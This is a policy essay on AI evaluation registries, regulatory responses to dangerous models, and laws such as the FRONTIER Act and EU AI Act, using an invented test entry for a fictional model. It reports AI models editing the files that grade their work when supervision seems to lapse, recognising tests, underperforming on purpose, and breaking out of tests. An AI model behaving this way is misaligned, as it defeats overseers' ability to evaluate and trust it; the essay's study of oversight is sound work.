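| Model and version | Pellow 3, version 3.2, with the tools that customers get; a digital fingerprint identifies the exact weights |
| Evaluator | Tarnbeck Laboratory, accredited for cyberattack, safeguard and behaviour tests, but not for biology |
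| Questions, filed before testing | Can the model take over a small company's network without human help? Can testers find a universal jailbreak? Does the model edit the files that grade its work when supervision seems to lapse? |
| Access | A version without safeguards, the model's visible reasoning, and remote access to its weights; no training records |
| Effort | 20 network runs of up to 10 hours each; 60 hours of jailbreak attempts by three people; 300 runs of the file test |
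| Results | Took over the network in 6 of 20 runs (30%; 95% confidence interval 12% to 54%). No universal jailbreak found. Edited the files in 9 of 300 runs (3%; interval 1.4% to 5.6%) |
| Limits | No biology tests. No security staff watched the network. The model mentioned being tested in 110 of the 300 file runs |
| Developer's reply | Pellow accepts the file results, but argues that its filters would stop a customer from attacking a network |
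| Corrective action | Pellow will retrain the model and tighten its filters by 1 June 2028; Tarnbeck has not yet checked either |
| Dates | Tested 6–24 March 2028; expires 24 September 2028, or sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change substantially |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. An official could use it to check whether the model on Pellow's servers is the one Tarnbeck tested. Filing the questions before testing begins would make it harder for Tarnbeck to drop a test that went badly for its client, because the entry would show a question with no answer.

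### Why "passed" would mislead

Suppose a model passed if it took over the test network in no more than half of its runs. Pellow's model would pass, with 30%, but the confidence interval extends to 54%, so the true rate could be above the limit. If the registry recorded only "passed", readers would not know this, or that the model had broken into a company's network six times.

The word "passed" would also not show how much testing was done. A business comparing Pellow's model with a competitor's would see two passes, even if the competitor's safeguards had withstood 600 hours of attempts to get past them and Pellow's only 60. It might assume that someone had tested both models for help with biological weapons, which Tarnbeck never did. And if Pellow trained the model further in April, the registry would still show "passed", although the file test no longer applied to the model on sale.

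Most people won't read a ten-line entry, so the registry needs short labels. It could give each question its own label, such as "problem found, fix not checked", "no problem found in 60 hours" or "not tested". These are only a few words longer than "passed" and much harder to misread.

### Three levels of readership

| Reader | What they would see of Pellow's entry |
|---|---|
| The public | The fields in the table, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed |
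| The regulator | Also the full report, the results of individual runs and the commercial information behind them |
| Cleared security officials | Also the working attacks, and anything else that would help someone repeat them |

The 2024 registry design is much more restrictive, as only approved officials could read the entries. McKernon and colleagues worry that test results could show criminals how to misuse a model, and that details of its design could help competitors or encourage them to race. They also expect a confidential registry to be easier to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. That is a reasonable argument for starting a registry, but it is much weaker once the entries include outside evaluators' work, because public scrutiny is one of the few ways to find out whether those evaluators are any good.

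Other developers and independent experts could also use some of the restricted information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments should receive details of how developers train and deploy their models. Independent experts would also receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards, as would developers that share their own. Sharing this information would help when one company finds a flaw that its competitors' models probably have too.

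Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A new alignment technique, for example, may be both a safeguard that others should know about and a valuable trade secret. Someone would therefore have to sort the findings one by one. The evaluator could propose who should be able to read each one, and the regulator could decide after hearing from the developer.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest sending different information to different agencies, so that biosecurity officials receive the biology results and cybersecurity officials the hacking results. This would limit the damage from a leak, which is a serious possibility. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records. A database of working attacks from every frontier developer would be at least as attractive to hackers. The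 registry should hold only a reference number for such material, which security officials would keep elsewhere.

### What does publication gain and risk?

Publishing the registry would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If Tarnbeck had found no jailbreaks in twelve models, and other evaluators had found jailbreaks in ten of them, anyone could see the discrepancy. If the registry were confidential, only officials could notice it, and they might have reasons to keep quiet about an evaluator they had accredited.

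It would also make a developer's account of its results easier to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began publishing its letters rejecting new drugs in July 2025, with some commercial details blacked out. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* says drug makers can no longer easily misrepresent why the agency rejected a drug, because the letter would contradict them. This is one analyst's opinion from an investor's point of view, but publication would work equally well as a check on AI developers.

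A comparison of two models' success rates means little if one evaluator allowed ten hours per run and the other allowed two. Publishing the registry's effort and access fields would let readers see such differences, although it wouldn't make the results comparable.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is the easiest to manage, because the public can usually understand what a model did in a test without knowing how the developer trained it. Instructions for misuse need more care. Tarnbeck could publish the fact that the model took over a network and leave out how, but criminals would still learn which model to try. The regulator could delay publishing such a result for a few weeks while the developer fixes the problem, though a delay is less useful if the model's weights are already public.

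Published tests can also end up in training data. A later model may then recall the answers, as OpenAI suspected GPT-6 Astra did with some of the flaws in ExploitBench. Detailed descriptions of alignment tests might help later models recognise the tests. Evaluators could publish a few sample questions, keep the rest private, and release tests once they stop using them.

Outsiders can't check whether a secret test was fair. An evaluator could deposit each test with the regulator and publish its digital fingerprint, so that if someone later questioned a result, the regulator could confirm that nobody had changed the test since. Experts with access to the questions would still have to judge their quality.

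### What would the FRONTIER Act put on record?

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would create what the summary from Rep. Trahan's office calls a "public registry", but the registry would contain no test results. The published list of large developers would omit their contact information, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the list would include the ownership details they file.

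Findings by outsiders would appear on the developers' own websites instead.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Whether the developer substantially followed its framework; deviations and the reasons for them; internal controls; the audit's method, staff and conflicts of interest | Scope, period, materials and methods; limits on the work; whether safeguards are adequate; weaknesses and recommended fixes |
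| Published within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
| Who can see the full report | The Under Secretary, although the clauses conflict | The Under Secretary and the Attorney General |
| How long the full report must be kept | While the developer has a frontier model in use, plus five years | Five years after the assessment |

The IVO report would include several fields from Pellow's invented entry, such as the methods, the limits and the corrective action. But the bill doesn't require the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results or an expiry date, so regulations would have to add them. The developer's reply goes to the Under Secretary in a separate report that nobody has to publish.

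A more serious gap is that developers don't have to tell the public when an IVO withdraws a favourable conclusion. The IVO must notify the Under Secretary and the developer, but the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. A favourable report could therefore stay on the developer's website for months after the IVO withdrew its conclusion. A journalist couldn't get the correction through a freedom of information request either, because the bill exempts IVO reports and supporting materials from disclosure. Congress should require developers to publish these corrections.

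The developer would redact both kinds of report. It could remove material to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. For IVO reports, the redactions would also have to be "reasonably necessary", and the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review. The bill does not give the IVO that right, although the IVO knows what the developer removed. The bill provides no such review for compliance audits.

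The bill is also unclear about who receives an unredacted audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the redacted report on request. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary a full copy of anything they publish with redactions under that part of the bill. Together, these clauses probably mean that the Under Secretary sees the full report and the Attorney General doesn't, even though the Attorney General would have to sue. It is similarly unclear whether states would receive redacted IVO reports. One clause gives them redacted copies, and another lets them sign up for the reports with no reference to redactions.

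The bill does not create a separate access level for cleared security officials. It allows the public version to omit a confidential annex and requires the Under Secretary to write rules for handling sensitive information. It limits access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but does not expressly apply that limit to IVO reports, which might describe a working attack.

The retention periods seem the wrong way round. Suppose a very large developer receives both reports in 2028 and is still selling frontier models in 2040. It would have to keep the compliance audit until at least 2045, but it could delete the adequacy assessment in 2033. An investigator looking into a disaster in 2034 would probably want the assessment more. Developers should keep both reports until at least five years after anyone last uses the model.

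### Do companies report when the law tells them to?

Medicine has the longest experience with a public registry that requires results. For many drug and device trials, a 2007 US law requires the company or institution running the trial to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Those that don't comply face fines of roughly $10,000 a day. A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers.

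In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and had reported at all for 2,686 (63.8%). The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest compliance, at 31.4%.

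DeVito and colleagues found no record of a single fine, although they estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. They think weak enforcement probably explains the poor compliance. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of sponsors facing strict enforcement. Experience also seems to matter. After adjusting for other differences, the odds that a trial's results had appeared were about 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest.

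Enforcement has since become only slightly tougher. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the site (RTTNews, *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results*, 2026). It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, but these letters were reminders, not formal notices of noncompliance (Gottfried, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). It sent formal letters to two companies in October (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). The drop from 36.2% of trials without results in 2019 is not good evidence of improvement, because the FDA used its own method to decide which trials counted.

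An AI registry would probably get more of its reports on time than ClinicalTrials.gov does, because it would cover a handful of large companies with legal departments rather than thousands of sponsors, many of them small. The penalties alone might have little effect, though. The FRONTIER Act's specific fine for operating without a current registration is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

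The more useful lesson is that outsiders could count the missing trial results. DeVito's group built a public tracker that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* was still being updated in November 2026. Nobody outside government could do this with a fully confidential registry. An AI registry should therefore publish when each evaluation is due and whether it has been submitted, even if the findings stay secret.

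Two other features of clinical trial registries are worth copying. Trial sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a company can't escape a deadline by leaving an old date in place. Sponsors also report results in a fixed set of tables, which Gottfried says cover the participants, the main and secondary outcomes, and any harmful events. Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found these tables more complete in many respects than medical journal articles about the same trials. A fixed form for AI evaluations would also make gaps easy to spot, although it couldn't show whether an evaluator had chosen good tests.

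### A register that already depends on outside assessors

The FedRAMP Marketplace is a public website that lists cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP is the federal programme that sets security requirements for those services. Under the process it has used for most of its history, a cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test its service, and an agency reads the results before deciding whether to authorise it. The listing shows the service, its security level, its status and the assessor's name. Agencies can read the full security documents, but the public cannot.

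FedRAMP is close to what an AI registry would need. Its assessors are accredited as inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020, one of the standards that could suit AI evaluators. They return every year, and the company reports on its security in between, so a listing doesn't depend on one old test. Agencies need authorised services, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to get listed, much as the 2024 design would rely on businesses to avoid unregistered models. Under FedRAMP, as under the FRONTIER Act, the company usually chooses and pays its assessor, which is a weakness.

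FedRAMP can summarise a service in one status because its assessors check a published list of security measures and the agencies that rely on the status can read the supporting documents. AI evaluators have no such agreed list, and most businesses that buy access to a model would see only the public entry. Like FedRAMP, an AI registry could tie each listing to a named, accredited assessor, but it should show a separate result for each question instead of a single status.

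## How would results feed regulatory decisions?

An official who finds a worrying result in a model's registry entry could leave it there for others to read, or could order the model off the market. The table lists possible responses from mildest to strongest, using the invented entry for Pellow's model, which took over a test network in 6 of 20 runs.

| Response | What it would mean for Pellow | Case for it | Main drawback |
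|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Customers and insurers read the finding and decide for themselves | It works even if officials can't yet say how much risk is too much | A hacking model mostly endangers people who aren't its customers |
| Demand for correction | Pellow must tighten its filters and pass a new test by a set date | It deals with the fault and keeps the model available | People can misuse the model in the meantime |
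| Waiting period | Pellow must send officials the results 30 days before release | Officials get time to object, but don't have to approve anything | A month is too short for a serious dispute |
| Conditions on use | Only vetted security firms get the hacking abilities | Defenders keep a useful tool | Someone has to do the vetting, and thieves can steal accounts |
| Approval before release | Pellow can't sell the model until the regulator agrees | Pellow has to show that the model is safe enough | Safe models wait too, and the public may take approval as a guarantee |
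| Suspension | Pellow must switch the model off until it fixes the fault | It can stop harm quickly | It cuts off everyone who relies on the model |
| Removal from the registry | Nobody may sell or buy the model | It ends legal sales completely | It has force only if the law bans unregistered models |

Milder responses need less evidence. A few successful break-ins are enough to justify an order to tighten the filters, because a needless fix would do Pellow little harm. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use should require much more evidence.

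As a penalty, marking a model's registry entry "suspended" would stop sales just as well as removing the entry. It would also keep the official record, which matters because people may still be running the model.

### Approval before release

Under milder rules, a developer can sell its model unless officials find a reason to object, but if the rules require approval before sale, a model with weak evidence of safety stays off the market.

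Drug approval is the usual comparison. Since 1938, US law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962, that it works. But a good drug trial is better evidence than any current alignment test. Researchers compare patients who were given the drug with patients who weren't, and the drug they test is the same one that is later sold. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do, and its developer may change it every month. Evaluators also have to use stand-ins for a catastrophe because they can't cause a real one.

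The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. FDA officials also have a reason to be slow, since the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved but rarely notices the patients who died waiting for a good one. Other critics think the FDA approves drugs too easily. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its outside advisers had voted against it. An AI regulator would face pressure both to delay approvals and to grant them too easily.

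Requiring approval is in one respect easier to justify for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, while a bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a comparison with aviation safety. According to Fudan University's summary of his views, he wants mandatory tests and outside audits for models above a computation threshold, and wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models with unacceptable risks. This is more like a veto than an approval requirement, because a developer could release its model unless the government objected.

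Requiring approval is easiest to defend when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, since no later order could recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a waiting period and a veto would provide most of that protection, because officials could still restrict the model after release.

### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. An evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

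| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A flagged model is therefore dangerous about 30% of the time (40/135), and a cleared one about 1.2% of the time (10/865). A law that automatically suspended every flagged model would suspend 95 safe models along with 40 dangerous ones, and one that automatically approved every cleared model would approve 10 dangerous ones for sale.

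Now suppose dangerous models underperform on purpose, and the evaluation catches only 40% of them. It flags 20 dangerous models and clears 30, so about 3.4% of cleared models are dangerous (30/885), nearly three times the earlier share. Officials might not notice, because the number of flagged models would fall only from 135 to 115.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% are dangerous and the evaluation is as accurate as it was at first, about 7% of flagged models are dangerous (8 of 107).

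Officials shouldn't ignore a warning just because it is probably wrong. Of the 135 flagged models, 95 are safe and 40 are dangerous. If a delay would prevent the harm, delaying all of them is worthwhile as long as releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times (95/40) as much damage as delaying a safe one. For catastrophic risks, it almost certainly does. But permanently withdrawing a safe model does far more damage than delaying it, so officials should look for other evidence before withdrawing a model. They could read the test records, compare the result with those of earlier versions, and hear the developer's explanation.

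Automatic consequences make more sense for facts that nobody needs to interpret. If Pellow misses the deadline for a new evaluation, for example, the law could bar it from releasing new versions until it submits one.

### When evaluators disagree

A second evaluation would help, but officials would need a rule for conflicting results. Suppose two evaluators test every model in the original example and make independent mistakes.

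| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 50 | Safe models flagged, out of 950 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either evaluator flags the model | 48 | About 181 | 21% |
| Act only if both flag it | 32 | About 10 | 77% |

Acting on a warning from either evaluator suits mild measures, such as a short delay, because it would miss only two of the 50 dangerous models if the evaluators' mistakes were independent. Requiring warnings from both suits a long suspension, because safe models would rarely be suspended. Real evaluators' mistakes will overlap, since a model that hides an ability from one could probably hide it from the other, so acting on either warning would catch fewer than 48 of the dangerous models.

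When evaluators disagree, officials should check whether they tested the same thing before applying any rule. AISI and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, and both could have been right because their tests differed. If the tests were the same, a break-in that both evaluators can reproduce should outweigh any number of failed attempts.

The FRONTIER Act has no rule for cases where a repeat assessment contradicts the first one. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by having a third evaluator examine the disputed point and by publishing the reasons for preferring one report.

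### A shutdown without a settled procedure

In June 2026 the US government took one of the strongest measures in the first table after learning of a single weakness. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Anthropic received an order on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models. The order relied on export controls and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers.

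Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, the recall came about because officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that other models on the market carried the same risks, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had an obvious interest in objecting, but the objection is a good one. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so recalling every model that could be jailbroken would leave very few on sale.

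The shutdown also hurt safety, because some allied governments lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to look for weaknesses in critical computer systems.

The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later. By then, members of Congress from both parties had asked for the order's legal basis and a legal technology company had sued (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department reserved the right to reconsider. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this approach volatile and argues that it undercuts AI safety and governance worldwide.

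The episode also makes the government's voluntary review look less voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the threat of immediate export controls backs that request. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, a condition on use that was milder than the order against Anthropic.

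### The FRONTIER Act's emergency route

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as sales, and would apply to every frontier developer.

For the largest developers, the process could begin with an IVO. Suppose Pellow has grown large enough to need one, and on 1 March its IVO concludes that Pellow's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

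| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 4 March | The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary, within 72 hours of its conclusion |
| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement |
| By 16 March | Pellow may apply for a hearing |
| By 15 April | The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide, within 30 days of the application |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding, and Pellow can now go to court |
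| 20 April | The provisional order would have lapsed on this date, 45 days after it began, without a final order |
| 17 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

The Secretary would normally have to hear Pellow and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and give Pellow the chance promptly afterwards. An earlier hearing could shorten the provisional order, which would lapse seven days after the decision.

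An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, the Secretary could require Pellow to block anonymous customers but still allow hospitals to use the model. An order would also normally cover retrained versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so Pellow couldn't escape it by releasing a lightly altered copy. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

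Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once Pellow met them or the danger passed. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Pellow the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The Secretary could decide the case personally or choose the official who conducts the hearing, so the department that issued the order would also rule on Pellow's challenge to it.

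Court review would come later and be limited. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could hear a challenge, and it could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court paused it. Judges would defer to the department on technical questions, which is sensible if the department's evidence is good.

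A more serious problem is that no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary suspended Pellow's model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, Pellow could challenge the suspension only on those grounds. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which limits the potential for abuse. Congress could limit it further by allowing court review after two weeks, with the order staying in force during the review.

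A decision not to act would get even less review. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer an IVO's referral, and the regular reports to Congress would cover orders issued but not necessarily referrals refused. State attorneys general who signed up would receive the referrals, but they couldn't issue an emergency order. The Secretary should have to answer each referral in writing within a few days and send Congress a copy.

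The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes this route as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule would have blocked the June order against Anthropic if the Commerce Department had cited that kind of risk to justify the order. A future administration might try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as keeping advanced technology from foreign rivals.

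### How dangerous is too dangerous?

The bill uses one standard for emergency orders and another for judging safeguards. Under the second, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose Pellow's model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, less than the benefits, so Pellow's safeguards are adequate. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $40 billion and the safeguards are inadequate. No current evaluation can distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so the IVO's verdict would depend on a guess.

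Even with perfectly accurate figures, this standard would weigh gains to Pellow and its customers against losses to people who might get nothing from the model. A better standard would set a maximum level of risk and consider benefits only below it. Officials would still have to estimate the risk, but an optimistic sales forecast could no longer justify a chance of disaster above that limit.

The standard for an emergency order does not include a model's benefits. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model if its risk was imminent, and only then, regardless of whether its benefits outweighed its risks. An IVO would have to refer a case only when the safeguards were inadequate and the danger was imminent.

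The bill's text mostly supports Fathom's complaint that the government would have too few tools to act before a catastrophe is imminent. If an IVO told Pellow to isolate its test machines from the internet, Pellow could apparently reply that it intended to do nothing. Pellow could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to reply or replying dishonestly, but the clause sets no penalty for refusing to make the fix.

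The bill does allow some earlier action. The Attorney General could sue Pellow for breaking its own safety framework, and the Under Secretary could order a check on whether Pellow had made the recommended changes. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that requirement appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so Pellow could argue that it doesn't authorise orders to developers.

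The emergency power may also reach further than Fathom assumes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. If a model on sale could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon, that chance is arguably already present, even if nobody is planning an attack. On this reading, the Secretary could suspend the model.

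Courts might reject that reading, because it makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress could avoid the dispute by reserving emergency orders for harm that might occur within weeks. It could then give the Under Secretary a separate power to order a specific fix by a set date, with daily fines for missing it.

### Europe's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

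The Commission normally starts with a formal request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Act lets it appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce that risk. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, so the Act largely provides what Fathom finds missing from the American bill.

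The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent its first requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some covered security and independent outside evaluations. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

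It later asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model, ordered a correction or issued a fine under these powers.

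Part of the difficulty may be legal. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the models were in tests when they broke out. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Commission could have strong powers over models on sale but little control over dangerous tests inside the companies.

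Campaign groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Compulsory outside evaluations would supply some of the evidence needed to check those claims before an incident.

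Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The extra time would help in a complicated case, but a fine in 2036 would do little about a model that the company had withdrawn in 2027.

Under the same draft, companies could see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers. This would protect the secrets of competitors and evaluators, but a company's own engineers are often best able to spot a mistake in a test. The Commission could let advisers show those engineers the relevant test records with other companies' information removed. A company that loses can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

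### Anthropic's proposal

Two days before the June order against its models, Anthropic had called for the government to have a legal power to block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this should go beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress. The full text, the *Advanced AI Framework* by Anthropic (2026), offers legislators several options. In one, a government agency would review companies' reports and outside evaluations for four kinds of violation:

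- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or ban the developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use. Anthropic wants civil penalties to rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

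Treating poor access for evaluators as a violation is an especially good idea. If a developer gave its evaluator only two days and no training records, the agency could stop the developer's next release without first proving that the current model was dangerous. The developer would then lose more by obstructing the evaluator than by cooperating.

The framework also includes possible safeguards against abuse. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy. In urgent cases it could take temporary measures, which would end if the court didn't uphold them. It would hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. Another option would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

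That limit would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it could also leave officials powerless to act on a danger they know about. Suppose Pellow's report and its evaluator both miss a dangerous ability, and CAISI then finds it. None of the four violations would have occurred. Elsewhere the framework says that a government agency should ideally be able to do the outside evaluations itself. That would solve this problem, but the limit would then restrain the agency much less, because the agency's own findings could create a violation.

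The fourth violation would also give Pellow a reason to understate its risks, since its own report could be used against it. Under the framework, the outside evaluator should review Pellow's report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. This would work only if the evaluator could disagree without harming its own interests. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

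### Who is responsible if an approved model causes harm?

Suppose the regulator clears Pellow's model after a favourable evaluation, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Even the fairly good evaluation in the earlier example let 10 dangerous models out of 1,000 through, so the law should settle in advance who pays for the damage.

Most of the responsibility should stay with Pellow. It knows the model best, earns money from it, and can keep looking for faults after approval. If approval protected Pellow from lawsuits, it would have less reason to look, and the hospital would bear the cost of the evaluator's mistake.

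The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal approval of a product blocks lawsuits over its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law that the device was unsafe. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over inadequate warnings. The law on medical devices expressly overrides differing state requirements, but the law on prescription drugs had no similar clause. A law on AI approval should therefore specify whether people can still sue.

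Anthropic's framework says that complying with a federal system should not give a developer immunity under state law, or even a presumption that it did nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give developers no immunity and would leave general state laws in force, so the hospital could probably still sue Pellow. The hospital would have little chance against the IVO, which the bill protects from most such claims. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants AI liability rules and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models.

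An evaluator should still answer for inventing results or hiding a failure, and Pellow should face heavier penalties if it withheld evidence. If both acted honestly and the regulator ignored a clear warning, the hospital would find it very hard to win damages, because US law generally protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy judgements. An independent inquiry could still establish what went wrong, but only if officials had recorded why they cleared the model, including which warnings they had read and why they had discounted them.

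## Is it too early to make evaluation mandatory?

Legislators have to decide how to regulate frontier AI before anyone understands its risks well. If they act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, a disaster may happen first. In its November 2026 report *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment calls this an "evidence dilemma". It considers California's SB 53 a partial solution because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules, but it expects California to need a stronger system of outside assessment.

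How hard this question is depends on what the law makes mandatory. Requiring a developer to have its model tested takes much less confidence in the tests than requiring the model to pass.

### The case for waiting

The most common argument for waiting is that evaluation methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but describes it as an open technical and policy challenge. Evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most.

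A law passed now might lock in the wrong methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, interviewed people who assess AI systems and found no agreement on standards or on who should set them. Several thought their own organisation was best placed for this, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. The institute warns that today's skills may not suit later systems, but also that assessors will struggle to become a profession without some agreement on what they should know.

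The industry wants flexibility for a similar reason. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders can do several kinds of work for a developer, and the right mix depends partly on the model.

This argument assumes that testing methods will catch up with the models, but they may be falling behind. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. If they are right, a government that waits until 2029 may be able to learn less about the newest models then than it could now.

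Immature tests can also be useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the exact setting of a test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

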